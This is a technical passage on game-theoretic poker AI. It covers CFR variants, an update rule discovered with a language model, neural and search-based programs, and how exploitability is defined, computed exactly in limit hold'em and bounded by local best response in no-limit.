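CFR+, which Oskari Tammelin published in 2014, resets negative totals to zero after every iteration. In the Kuhn example, checking the jack had a total of −0.375 after the first iteration, which offset part of the next correction. With the reset, the totals after the second iteration would be 0.375 for betting and 1 for checking, so player one would bet the jack 27% of the time instead of 37.5%. CFR+ also updates the players in turn and gives later iterations more weight in the average. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the error of CFR+ shrinks in practice like $1/T$ instead of $1/\sqrt{T}$. Bowling and colleagues used CFR+ to compute their near-perfect solution of limit hold'em.

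Discounted CFR, published by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm in 2019, shrinks old regrets instead of resetting negative totals to zero. With its usual settings, it halves negative totals on every iteration and multiplies positive ones by $t^{1.5}/(t^{1.5}+1)$, which soon gets close to one. Early mistakes against a nearly random opponent therefore affect the totals less and less. Predictive versions also count the latest regret twice, on the assumption that the next iteration will resemble this one.

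*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of these changes in versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex where players cannot see each other's moves. In the "abrupt" versions, a player who picks an occupied space loses the turn. A win scores 1 and a loss −1. The table gives exploitability after 512 iterations. In fictitious play, an older method, each player repeatedly adopts a best response to the opponent's average strategy so far.

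| Method | Abrupt dark Hex | Phantom tic-tac-toe | Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | 0.193 | 0.102 | 0.287 |
| CFR | 0.0296 | 0.0108 | 0.0162 |
| CFR+ | 0.0012 | 0.0016 | 0.0005 |
| Discounted CFR | 0.0010 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |

### Update rules found by a language model

People designed all of these variants by hand. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search for better ones. Their system, AlphaEvolve, kept a collection of programs, starting with CFR+. It repeatedly gave one to Gemini 2.5 Pro with an instruction to reduce exploitability. The model could change how the program accumulated regrets, converted them into a strategy and averaged the strategies. AlphaEvolve then measured each new program's exploitability after 1,000 iterations in four small games, including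 two-player Leduc and three-player Kuhn poker.

The best program the search found had the lowest exploitability on 15 of 18 games, compared with seven existing methods, and ranked in the top three on the rest. It was also complicated. Li and colleagues removed its parts one at a time and found that some helped only on the four games used in the search. They kept three ideas and called the result WOP-CFR:

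- The program leaves the first 500 iterations out of the average.
- It discounts negative regrets slightly faster than usual. The share that survives each iteration starts at a half and falls to about a third by iteration 1,000.
- It adds a prediction of the next regret and raises the result to the power 1.5, so regrets of 4 and 1 give odds of 8 to 1 instead of 4 to 1.

The simpler version's exploitability was typically about 24% lower than the complicated version's on the 14 games not used in the search. It was about six times as high on the four games that were used, which suggests that the extra parts had been closely fitted to those games.

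The most important idea, waiting 500 iterations before averaging, may also be fitted to the test. Without the delay, the complicated version's exploitability on the new games rose about a hundredfold. But the search scored every program at iteration 1,000, and a delay that suits a run of that length may not suit one of 10,000 iterations. A program stopped at iteration 400 would have no average. Li and colleagues give no proof that their rules converge, ran the search once, and tested only games with fewer than 350,000 information sets. The discovery is a real improvement on small games, and its individual ideas were close to ones already published.

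### Choosing bet sizes

No version of CFR can handle every bet in no-limit hold'em, where a player with 20,000 chips has thousands of choices. Researchers therefore allow only a few bet sizes, in addition to grouping cards. *BluffJAX* (Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo, 2026), a collection of fast game simulators, allows raises of half the pot, the whole pot or all the player's chips.

Opponents can still bet other amounts, and a program with a fixed strategy has to treat each one as a size its strategy covers. Rounding to the nearest size lets opponents exploit the program. Suppose its strategy covers half-pot and pot-sized bets and calls them at the equilibrium rates worked out earlier, two thirds and one half. With 100 chips in the pot, the program treats a bet of 76 as a bet of 100 and folds half the time. A bluff of 76 then wins 100 as often as it loses 76, for an average profit of 12 chips.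 With strong hands the opponent can bet 74 instead, which the program treats as 50 and calls too often.

Sam Ganzfried and Sandholm proposed a better rule in 2013. With bets measured as fractions of the pot, the program treats a bet of $x$ as the smaller known size $A$ with probability

$$f(x)=\frac{(B-x)(1+A)}{(B-A)(1+x)}$$

and otherwise as the larger size $B$. For a bet of three quarters of the pot, this gives 43% for the half-pot size and 57% for the pot-sized one. The program then calls $0.43\times\tfrac23+0.57\times\tfrac12$, or 57%, of the time. This is exactly the equilibrium rate for a bet of that size, $1/(1+0.75)$, in the simple river game from which they derived the rule.

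The rule is only a partial fix in real hold'em, because the program then plays as if the pot were a different size. If it treats a bet of 75 as 100 and calls, it follows a strategy for a pot of 300 chips when the pot holds only 250. The opponent can choose bet sizes that maximize these errors.

### Neural networks in place of tables

A program that uses tables also can't apply what it learns about one hand to similar hands. Deep CFR (Brown et al., 2018) replaces the table of regrets with a neural network that estimates regrets from the cards and the betting. On each iteration, the program samples many hands, stores the regrets it calculates, and trains the network on a large sample of the regrets stored so far. A second network learns the average strategy from separately stored data.

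The network has to predict counterfactual values of very different sizes, because each is weighted by the probability that the opponent's play leads to that situation. This probability can be a third at the start of Kuhn poker and a millionth late in a long hand. Xu and colleagues instead train on the advantage, which is the unweighted difference between an action's value and the current strategy's value. They also update each network from the previous iteration's network, which lets them imitate discounting and the CFR+ floor.

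Neural fictitious self-play, which Johannes Heinrich and David Silver introduced in 2016, uses ordinary reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards). One network learns a best response to the opponents it meets. Another approximates the first network's average strategy by learning to copy its past behaviour. During training, the program mostly plays the average strategy and sometimes plays the best response, commonly 10% of the time. The method doesn't need a game tree, but it has to keep learning best responses to opponents whose strategies are changing.

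### Search during play

The strongest hold'em programs prepare a strategy in advance and also solve the current position during play. Solving during play lets them include the opponent's exact bet instead of treating it as one of the bet sizes in the prepared strategy.

As described earlier, a solution to one position can be terrible as part of a whole strategy. DeepStack guards against this by letting the opponent choose, at the start of the position, between playing on and taking a fixed payment. The payment for each hand the opponent might hold equals the limit that DeepStack calculated earlier for that hand. In the river example, bluffing is worth nothing at equilibrium, so the payment for a weak hand is zero. If DeepStack always folded, the opponent could play on with every weak hand and win 100 chips. The solver therefore finds a strategy that calls often enough to prevent this.

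DeepStack also stops searching before the end of the hand. A neural network estimates what each possible private hand is worth at that point, given the pot, the shared cards and both players' ranges. The main networks were trained on about ten million random turn positions and one million random flop positions, all solved in advance.

Libratus, by Brown and Sandholm, first used Monte Carlo CFR to compute a complete strategy for a simplified version of the game. It used that strategy early in a hand. From the turn onward, it solved a more detailed version of the rest of the hand, and it solved again whenever the opponent bet an amount that version did not include.

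ReBeL, published by Brown and colleagues in 2020, learns its value network from self-play instead of random positions. It treats the public state and both players' ranges as a single position visible to both players, so it can train much as a chess program does, by searching, playing and learning from the results. ReBeL stops CFR at a random iteration and plays that iteration's strategy. The opponent doesn't know which iteration was chosen, so it is in effect playing against CFR's average strategy.

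Student of Games, by Schmid and colleagues (2023), applies a similar method to games with and without hidden information. Its search adds branches to the game tree as it runs CFR, concentrating on promising lines. The same algorithm learned to play chess, Go, hold'em and the board game Scotland Yard.

All four programs must track every hand a player might hold. In heads-up hold'em there are at most 1,326. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) reports that an average information set in the card game dou dizhu contains about $10^{23}$ situations. Methods that never list these possibilities would be useful in many more games, provided they can learn to play well.

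### Policy gradients against the specialised methods

Policy-gradient learning trains a neural network that takes what the player can see as input and outputs a probability for each action. After the program has played some hands against itself, training raises the probabilities of actions that turned out better than expected. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the most widely used version, limits how far each update can change the strategy. PPO doesn't average its strategies over time, so researchers long assumed that in games like poker it would cycle between strategies without reaching equilibrium.

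Magnetic mirror descent (MMD), a policy-gradient method from 2023, adds a pull that dampens the circling. At each step, the new strategy $\pi$ maximises

$$\sum_{a}\pi(a)\,q(a)\;-\;\alpha\,D(\pi,\rho)\;-\;\frac{D(\pi,\pi_{\text{old}})}{\eta},$$

where $q(a)$ is the value of an action and $D$ measures how much two strategies differ. The middle term pulls the strategy toward a reference $\rho$, usually random play, and the last keeps it near the previous strategy $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The pull lets the latest strategy settle down, but it settles some way from equilibrium unless $\alpha$ shrinks during training or the reference moves.

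Rudolph and colleagues pointed out that PPO has counterparts to all three terms, including an optional "entropy bonus" for playing randomly. They suspected that earlier researchers had set this bonus too low, so they compared seven methods on liar's dice and four hidden-move versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex, which have from 6 to 27 million information sets. Three were policy-gradient methods: PPO, MMD and a PPO variant called PPG. The other four were neural fictitious self-play, a neural form of CFR called ESCHER, a population-based method called PSRO, and R-NaD, the method behind a strong program for the board game Stratego. They tested each method with 50 random settings per game, then reran the best five with new random seeds. Every run lasted 10 million steps, and the 7,000 runs took 345,000 processor hours.

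The three policy-gradient methods did best and were about equal. Fictitious self-play and R-NaD sometimes matched them, while ESCHER was never competitive. In abrupt dark Hex, at least half of PSRO's settings ended with an exploitability of 1, the worst possible. The best entropy bonuses were between 0.05 and 0.2, whereas popular software defaults to 0.01 or less.

This is strong evidence that earlier comparisons were unfair to PPO, but weaker evidence that PPO is better than the specialised methods in general. None of the games is poker, four of the five are alike, and the study tested only one version of each specialised method. Rudolph and colleagues also expected the study to favour policy gradients, though they published every run. The results are not evidence against tabular CFR. In a check on the study's MMD code, an opponent trained to exploit the finished strategy won about 0.20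 per game in abrupt dark Hex. Discounted CFR reached an exploitability of 0.001 in the same game, although it was given the rules and traversed the whole game tree 512 times.

Reddi and colleagues did test poker, with results less favourable to PPO. They trained each learning method on 10 million samples with ten random seeds. In Kuhn poker, where random play has an exploitability of 0.458 chips per hand, PPO clearly beat random play but kept oscillating. Adding fictitious self-play improved PPO, and Deep CFR came close to equilibrium after 100 iterations. In Leduc, where random play has an exploitability of 2.374, fictitious self-play again helped PPO, but neither this combination nor Deep CFR got close to equilibrium.

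The programs' trouble in Leduc may come partly from their inputs. The listed inputs are the player's card, the shared card and the chips each player has put in, but not the player's position or the order of the bets. At the start of the second round, when both players have put in equal chips, the inputs are the same whether the program is first to act or the opponent has just checked. The inputs for Kuhn poker include position and are enough to identify every information set.

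Other results from 2026 suggest that PPO can do much better in Kuhn poker with careful tuning. In *EMAgnet*, Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026) compared PPO's usual pull toward random play with a pull toward a running average of the network's own past weights. For each method, they tried 700 settings with three runs per setting, then ran the best setting with 24 new seeds. *GARIP* (2026) also uses a running average as its reference, but reports results at default settings. Its scores are the sum of both players' possible gains, so the table shows half of each score to match the others.

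| Method | Exploitability in Kuhn poker (chips per hand) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.458 | Reddi and colleagues |
| MMD, default settings | 0.27 | *GARIP* |
| R-NaD, default settings | 0.15 | *GARIP* |
| GARIP, default settings | 0.038 | *GARIP* |
| PPO pulled toward random play, tuned | 0.022 to 0.026 | Maidment and colleagues |
| PPO pulled toward its own average, tuned | 0.013 | Maidment and colleagues |

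Tuning a method's settings changes results more than most switches between methods do, so a comparison that tunes only one side shows very little. The advantage of pulling a program toward a moving average of its own play, instead of toward random play, makes sense when many actions are bad. Maidment and colleagues added a "forfeit" action to Kuhn poker that is worse than any normal result. The pull toward random play keeps pushing the program to forfeit, but the pull toward its own average soon stops doing so. Exploitability was 0.022 to 0.027 with the pull toward random play and about 0.01 with the moving average. No-limit hold'em also offers many bets that a good player would almost never make.

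Fan and Farina changed a different part of PPO, its estimate of how good each action was. Suppose a player makes a good bet on the flop, and its strategy later bluffs the river half the time. Whether it happens to bluff changes the result of the hand but not the quality of the flop bet. PPO's usual estimate includes this noise, which never goes away because equilibrium play stays random. Their method trains a second network, which sees both players' cards, to value each action, and uses those values to remove the noise from later choices. On three of the games from Rudolph and colleagues' study, after about four million training games, its exploitability was at least 15% lower than that of tuned versions of PPO and MMD.

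Fan and Farina trained their program on about 330 million hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em, which took 63 hours on four graphics processors. The program chose among at most 16 actions at a time and did no search during play. Over a million hands, it beat Slumbot by 33 ± 19 mbb/hand, which they say is not a decisive win. The result is still notable for a method that uses neither CFR nor search, but beating one fixed program doesn't show how close the strategy is to equilibrium.

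## How exploitability is defined and computed exactly

A win over Slumbot is evidence about how a strategy does against one opponent. Exploitability measures the strategy's average result against the opponent that would beat it by the most. This average is computed exactly, so luck doesn't affect it.

### The formulas

Let $u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$ be player one's average winnings when the players use strategies $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. The best-response value against player two's strategy is the most that any strategy can win from it:

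$$b_1(\sigma_2)=\max_{\sigma_1'}u_1(\sigma_1',\sigma_2).$$

If player two followed an equilibrium strategy, player one could win at most the value of the game, $v_1$. The exploitability of player two's strategy is the excess over that value:

$$\varepsilon_2(\sigma_2)=b_1(\sigma_2)-v_1.$$

In a large game, nobody knows $v_1$ in advance. But one player's value is the negative of the other's, so the values cancel when the calculation covers both seats, as *Approximate exploitability* (2020) shows:

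$$\text{NashConv}(\sigma)=\varepsilon_1(\sigma_1)+\varepsilon_2(\sigma_2)=b_1(\sigma_2)+b_2(\sigma_1).$$

NashConv is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other player's strategy stays the same. The exploitability of the whole strategy is usually defined as half of NashConv. A player who alternates between the two seats loses this much per hand, on average, against a best response.

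### Random play in Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose the opponent chooses at random, so it bets half the time when it can and calls half the time when it faces a bet. The table shows what a best response wins with each card.

| Responder's card | Moving first | Moving second |
|---|---|---|
| King | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Queen | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Jack | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.4167 |

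When the responder moves first, betting is at least as good as checking with every card. With the king, the responder wins one chip if the opponent folds and two if the opponent calls, for an average of 1.5. Checking the king and then calling does equally well. With the queen, a bet wins one chip if the opponent folds and breaks even on average if the opponent calls, because the caller is equally likely to have the jack or the king. With the jack, a bet wins one chip if the opponent folds and loses two if the opponent calls.

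When the responder moves second, it faces a bet half the time and a check half the time. With the king, it wins two chips by calling a bet and averages 1.5 by betting after a check. With the queen, it breaks even by calling a bet and averages 0.5 by betting after a check. With the jack, it loses one chip by folding to a bet and averages −0.5 by bluffing after a check.

NashConv is therefore $0.5+0.4167=0.9167$, and exploitability is 0.4583, as Reddi and colleagues report for random play. The value of the game is −1/18 for player one and 1/18 for player two. Against a best response, random play falls short of these values by 0.361 chips per hand as player one and 0.556 as player two, which also add up to 0.9167.

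The responder must choose one action for a whole information set because it cannot tell the situations in that set apart. When player two holds the queen and faces a bet, calling wins two chips from the jack and loses two to the king, while folding always loses one. If player two could see the other card, it would call against the jack and fold against the king, averaging 0.5 instead of zero. The second seat's overall average would then rise from 0.4167 to 0.5. A program that picks the best action separately for each hidden card therefore computes the winnings of a player who can see the opponent's card, not those of a legitimate best response.

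### Papers differ by a factor of two

*OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a widely used library of games and learning algorithms, defines exploitability as NashConv divided by the number of players. *Easy as ABCs* (2024) and *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) use the same word for the undivided sum. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) defines it as the largest gain available to any one player. When both players play randomly in Kuhn poker, player two has the largest available gain, 0.542 chips per hand, because they lose 0.125 on average but could win 0.4167 with a best response.

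The same strategy therefore has an exploitability of 0.458, 0.917 or 0.542, depending on the paper. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), which reproduces published experiments, had to account for whether the originals reported exploitability or NashConv, and for results sometimes given in thousandths of a blind. The easiest way to tell which definition a paper uses is to compare its score for uniform random play in Kuhn poker with these three numbers.

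### Walking the game tree

A program computes a best response much as in the calculation by hand, visiting every state of the game once. On the way down the tree, it keeps a "reach probability" for each hand the opponent could hold, which is the chance that the deal and the opponent's strategy would lead to this point. When play ends, the program multiplies each possible result by its reach probability and adds up the results that the responder cannot tell apart.

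The program then works back toward the start. At the opponent's decisions and at each deal, it adds the branch values, which are already weighted by probability. At the responder's own decisions, it keeps only the action with the highest value. The total at the start of the tree is the best-response value.

For example, suppose player two in Kuhn poker holds the queen and faces a bet. The opponent holds the jack in one of the six possible deals and the king in another. A random opponent bets half the time, so the reach probability is 1/12 for each of these two hands. Calling is worth $2/12-2/12=0$ and folding is worth $-1/12-1/12=-1/6$, so the program chooses to call.

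Computing a best response takes only one pass through the game tree because the opponent's strategy is fixed. Computing an equilibrium with CFR takes many passes because both strategies keep changing. But even one pass was impractical for limit hold'em. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) puts the number of game states at $9.17\times10^{17}$, which would take about ten years to visit at three billion states per second.

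### Making the calculation feasible

Johanson, Waugh and colleagues made four changes that give the same answer with far less work.

Their program walks through public states, which contain only what an onlooker could see. In the ordinary method, the responder's tree has a separate branch for each of its private hands, and the program looks up the opponent's strategy again on every branch. These lookups all return the same result, because the opponent cannot see the responder's cards. The new program looks up the strategy once at each public state and carries a list of reach probabilities, one for each of the opponent's hands. It returns a list of values, one for each of the responder's hands. With up to 1,326 hands per player, this removes up to 1,325 of every 1,326 lookups. The researchers estimate that it made the calculation about 110 times as fast.

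The program also evaluates all hands together at a showdown by sorting them by strength and keeping running totals, as described earlier for equity. This takes about an eighth of the time needed to compare every pair of hands.

The third change uses suit symmetry to make the public tree 21.5 times smaller, but it would give wrong answers for a strategy that treats the suits differently.

Finally, the program splits the tree into parts that separate processors can handle. Seven betting sequences lead to the flop, and there are 1,755 different flops after allowing for symmetry, which makes 12,285 parts for each seat. Each part took about four and a half minutes. The whole calculation took 76 processor-days, or just over a day on 72 processors.

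### Competition programs under the worst case

This method let researchers measure how far the programs in the Annual Computer Poker Competition were from equilibrium. Several 2010 entrants supplied their programs' strategies. All figures are in mbb/hand, and the middle column gives results against Rockhopper, the competition's top-ranked program.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
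|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

For comparison, a player who always folds has an exploitability of 750, one who always calls 1,163, and one who always raises 3,698. A strong professional aims to win at least 50. All seven programs were much less exploitable than these trivial strategies, but a perfect opponent could have beaten even the best program by more than twice a professional's target.

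Exploitability predicted the competition's results poorly. Rockhopper ranked first although it was more than twice as exploitable as Hyperborean.IRO. PULPO was the second most exploitable program in the table, but it lost to Rockhopper by only 9 mbb/hand and won the 2010 event that rewarded total winnings against all entrants. PULPO always takes the same action in the same situation, which a perfect opponent could exploit, but Rockhopper was designed to play near equilibrium and did not look for such weaknesses. A match gives only a lower bound on exploitability. PULPO's loss implies an exploitability of at least about 9 mbb/hand, while the true figure is 399.

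### Solving limit hold'em

In 2015, Bowling and colleagues used the same calculation to show that Cepheus, their strategy for heads-up limit hold'em, had an exploitability of only 0.986 mbb/hand. They called the game "essentially weakly solved". A weak solution covers play from the start of the game, and "essentially" means that a lifetime of play would not be enough to tell Cepheus from an exact solution.

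They set the threshold by imagining an opponent who plays the perfect counter-strategy for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years. That is about 61.3 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about five big blinds, so one time in twenty the opponent's average result will fall short of its expected value by at least

$$\frac{1.64\times5}{\sqrt{61{,}320{,}000}}\approx0.00105\text{ big blinds},$$

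or about 1 mbb/hand. Against a strategy with a lower exploitability than this, even a perfect opponent would have at least a one in twenty chance of finishing a lifetime behind.

Cepheus took 1,579 passes of CFR+ through the full game, with no card abstraction. The computation ran for 68.5 days and used 900 core-years of processing. Storing the values as four-byte numbers would have required 262 terabytes, but compression reduced this to 10.9 terabytes. The researchers spent part of the time computing an average strategy, but it was more exploitable than the latest one, so they kept the latest, although the theory of standard CFR gives a guarantee only for the average.

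Measuring each seat separately also bounds the value of the game. On average, Cepheus wins at least 87.7 mbb/hand as the dealer against any opponent, and it loses at most 89.7 when the opponent is the dealer. The dealer's advantage therefore lies between these figures, and the gap between them is NashConv, which is twice the exploitability.

Cepheus made it possible to compare older programs' worst-case losses with their losses to a nearly perfect player. Each of these programs played it for two million hands, with every deal played twice and the seats swapped:

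| Program | Exploitability (mbb/hand) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb/hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27.4 ± 2.9 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22.2 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |

Hyperborean 2009 lost less to Cepheus than the two older programs did, but a best response would have won about 23 times as much from it as Cepheus did. Its designers had solved the simplified game in separate fragments and joined the solutions. This allowed a finer abstraction but gave no worst-case guarantee for the combined strategy.

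People who played Cepheus on its website lost far more than these programs did. The researchers took the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands, ranked them on half their hands and measured their results on the other half, so that luck in the ranking hands wouldn't affect the results. Without adapting to its opponents, Cepheus won 87 mbb/hand from the top fifth and 225 from the bottom fifth.

### When a finer abstraction makes a strategy worse

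Before researchers could measure exploitability in hold'em, they assumed that solving a more detailed version of the game would bring a program closer to equilibrium. Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues tested this assumption in Leduc hold'em and found that it can fail (*Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, 2009).

In one simplified version, neither player could tell a jack from a queen before the shared card appeared. The first player's strategy from that version had an exploitability of 272 thousandths of a bet per hand in the real game. When both players could distinguish all three ranks, it rose to 360. Allowing more bet sizes also raised exploitability in a no-limit version of Leduc. A strategy from a game in which all-in was the only bet had an exploitability of 238, and adding a pot-sized bet for both players raised it to 373.

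Waugh and colleagues explain the problem with a small game in which two players choose at the same time. The numbers are the program's winnings:

| | Opponent plays a | Opponent plays b | Opponent plays c | Opponent plays d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program plays A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Program plays B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose the simplified version allows the program only B and the opponent only c. The program plays B, which wins at least 5 in the full game whatever the opponent does. If the simplified version also allows A, the solver switches to A, because A wins 8 against c and B wins only 5. The solver chooses A without accounting for d, but in the full game the opponent can answer with d, and the program then wins nothing.

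Giving the simulated opponent more choices can also produce a worse strategy. If the opponent has only a and b, the program can guarantee 7 by playing B at least five eighths of the time. This range includes the correct strategy for the full game, which plays B eight ninths of the time and guarantees 5.3 there. Adding c makes B less attractive, so the new solution plays it only six elevenths of the time. In the full game, that strategy guarantees only 3.3, less than any solution to the version with only a and b.

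A simplified game can also have several equilibria whose exploitability in the real game differs greatly. In one Leduc abstraction, the solver happened to find an equilibrium with an exploitability of 346, while the least exploitable equilibrium of the same abstraction had 233.

Refining an abstraction can't make the solution more exploitable if the abstraction simplifies only the program's own choices and the simulated opponent can use every strategy in the real game. Solving such a game finds the least exploitable strategy the abstraction allows, and a finer abstraction allows all the old strategies as well as new ones. In Leduc, with an unrestricted opponent, exploitability fell from 219 when the program couldn't tell its private cards apart to 55 when it could distinguish all three ranks.

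Storing an unrestricted opponent's strategy in hold'em normally takes too much memory. In 2012, Johanson and colleagues avoided this with CFR-BR, which trains a simplified strategy against an opponent that plays a best response in the real game for most of the hand. The program computes that response for one part of the game at a time and then discards it. The CFR-BR program in the table above used the same abstraction as Hyperborean 2011 and was about a third as exploitable, but it did no better against Cepheus.

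The pathologies seem to be less common in limit hold'em than in Leduc. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues tried four ways of grouping cards, and with each one, larger abstractions gave less exploitable strategies. But they also found a case where solving a slightly wrong game helped. With correct payoffs, one small abstraction gave a strategy with an exploitability of 267 mbb/hand. Solving it with a 7% bonus for the winner of each hand lowered the strategy's exploitability in the real game to 261 mbb/hand. They suggest that the false payoffs may have hidden some of the errors caused by abstraction.

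### What the calculation requires

Calculating exploitability exactly requires the strategy's action probabilities at every information set. Hand histories don't provide these, nor do matches against a program whose workings are hidden. Even access to the program may not be enough if it is slow. Bowling and colleagues could not calculate the exploitability of PsOpti4, a program from 2003, because it took too long to choose its actions. A program that changes its play during a match has no fixed strategy to measure.

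The result also assumes an opponent who knows the whole strategy before play begins. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues think it unlikely that an opponent without this knowledge could win the full 135 mbb/hand from the best program in their 2010 table. The figure also does not measure how much a strategy wins from weak players, as PULPO's success illustrates.

Some games are also too large for exploitability to be computed exactly. *NashPG* (2025) reports exact exploitability in Kuhn and Leduc poker but relies partly on head-to-head matches in games too large for the calculation. In no-limit hold'em, researchers can usually find only lower bounds on exploitability.

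### Three or more players

NashConv is also defined for three or more players. It is the sum of what each player could gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs, and it is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. But a score of zero no longer means that a player is protected from losing, because one player's change of strategy can help a second player at the expense of a third.

This can happen even when nobody makes a mistake. In *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013) found a family of equilibria in which one player can shift winnings from one opponent to the other by switching strategies within the family.

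Players can also choose incompatible equilibria. Facebook AI illustrates this in its description of Pluribus with a game in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any equally spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player picks its point from a different arrangement, two players may end up side by side.

Finding an equilibrium is also harder with three players, because CFR is not guaranteed to reach one. In three-player Kuhn poker with five cards, Ganzfried found that CFR's average strategy improved quickly for several hundred iterations and then became much worse. Ganzfried's method directly adjusts all three strategies to reduce the sum of what each player could gain by changing strategy alone. After 20,000 iterations, no player could gain more than 0.0016 this way. This shows that the three strategies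 are close to equilibrium as a set, but not how any one of them would do against other opponents.

Equilibrium strategies can still work well in practice. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) reports that a program using an exact equilibrium strategy for three-player Kuhn poker beat a variety of realistic opponents. The program's designers had to choose one equilibrium from an infinite family with 21 free parameters, and no theorem guarantees that their choice would do as well against different opponents.

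## Estimating exploitability in full no-limit hold'em

The exact best-response calculation that took 76 processor-days in limit hold'em is infeasible in no-limit, even with faster computers, because the largest no-limit game in the computer competition has about $2\times10^{147}$ times as many information sets. Some programs also don't have a complete strategy to examine. DeepStack, for example, calculates its action probabilities only when it has to act, which took about three seconds per action in the matches that Moravčík and colleagues ran.

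Researchers instead look for an opponent that beats the program by as much as possible, and treat that opponent's winnings as a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

### Why any opponent gives a lower bound

By definition, no strategy wins more from a program than a best response does. Let $\sigma$ be the program's strategy and $\tau$ the strategy of a tester who plays both seats equally often. Then

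$$\frac{u_1(\tau_1,\sigma_2)+u_2(\sigma_1,\tau_2)}{2}\;\le\;\frac{b_1(\sigma_2)+b_2(\sigma_1)}{2},$$

and the right side is the program's exploitability. If the tester wins 200 mbb/hand on average, exploitability is at least 200.

The tester has to play legally, so it can't see the program's cards, but it can use the program's strategy, as a best response does. A badly designed tester gives a low bound that is still valid. If the tester loses, the bound is negative and therefore useless, because exploitability is never below zero.

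The bound applies to the tester's true average, which researchers can only estimate from a limited number of hands, so they usually quote the lower end of the margin of error when they want to be safe.

### Local best response, step by step

Lisý and Bowling published a tester for poker in 2016 called local best response (LBR). It never works out a complete strategy. It plays ordinary hands against the program and chooses each action with a short calculation:

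1. It tracks the program's range. At the start, every hand that doesn't conflict with LBR's own cards is equally likely. After each action by the program, LBR updates the range by Bayes' rule. It gets the action probabilities from the program itself, so the range is exact.
2. It deals out every possible set of remaining shared cards and computes its chance $w$ of winning a showdown against that range.
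3. It values each action as if both players will check or call for the rest of the hand. Folding is worth zero. With $P$ chips in the pot and $c$ chips to call, calling is worth $wP-(1-w)c$. For a bet or raise of $a$ more chips, LBR also computes the probability $f$ that the program folds at once, and its chance $w'$ of beating the hands that don't fold. The bet is worth

$$fP+(1-f)\left[w'(P+a)-(1-w')(c+a)\right].$$

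4. It takes the action with the highest value, or folds if none is worth more than zero.

Suppose LBR acts first on the river with 100 chips in the pot. Its hand beats the weak 70% of the program's range and loses to the strong 30%. The program never folds a strong hand. It folds 20% of its weak hands to a bet of 100 and 90% of them to a bet of 1,000.

| Action | Calculation | Value in chips |
|---|---|---|
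| Check | 0.70 × 100 | 70 |
| Bet 100 | 0.14 × 100 + 0.56 × 200 − 0.30 × 100 | 96 |
| Bet 1,000 | 0.63 × 100 + 0.07 × 1,100 − 0.30 × 1,000 | −160 |

LBR bets 100, because this program calls a pot-sized bet with too many weak hands.

The calculation ignores the possibility that the program will raise, and on earlier rounds it ignores all later betting. These errors can make LBR choose badly, but they don't affect how its play is scored. LBR plays against the program's real strategy, recalculating whenever it has to act again, and the bound is the average number of chips LBR wins.

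LBR takes less computation than an exact calculation but more than a match. For each bet it evaluates, it needs the program's response with every hand the program could hold. With 56 bets and 1,326 hands, that can mean about 74,000 times the computation of an ordinary match. Programs that solve a position for all their hands at once need only about 57 times as much. With the full list of bets, a batch of 1,000 hands took Lisý and Bowling up to eight hours, and they ran many batches in parallel.

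### What it found in the competition programs

The top three programs in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition were less than 24 mbb/hand apart in their matches with one another. Lisý and Bowling tested the second- and third-place programs, Slumbot and Act1, along with two older entries from the University of Alberta. The table gives LBR's winnings in mbb/hand. In the rows where LBR acts only in the last two rounds, it checks or calls in the earlier ones.

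| What LBR could do | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call, all rounds | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 |
| Also bet the pot or all in, last two rounds | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |
| 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |

Act1's best figure, 3,302 ± 122 mbb/hand, is the smallest of the four programs'. Lisý and Bowling could therefore say with 97.5% confidence that every program they tested was exploitable for more than 3,180 mbb/hand, over four times what a player would lose by folding every hand. As in limit hold'em, matches between the programs had not revealed these weaknesses.

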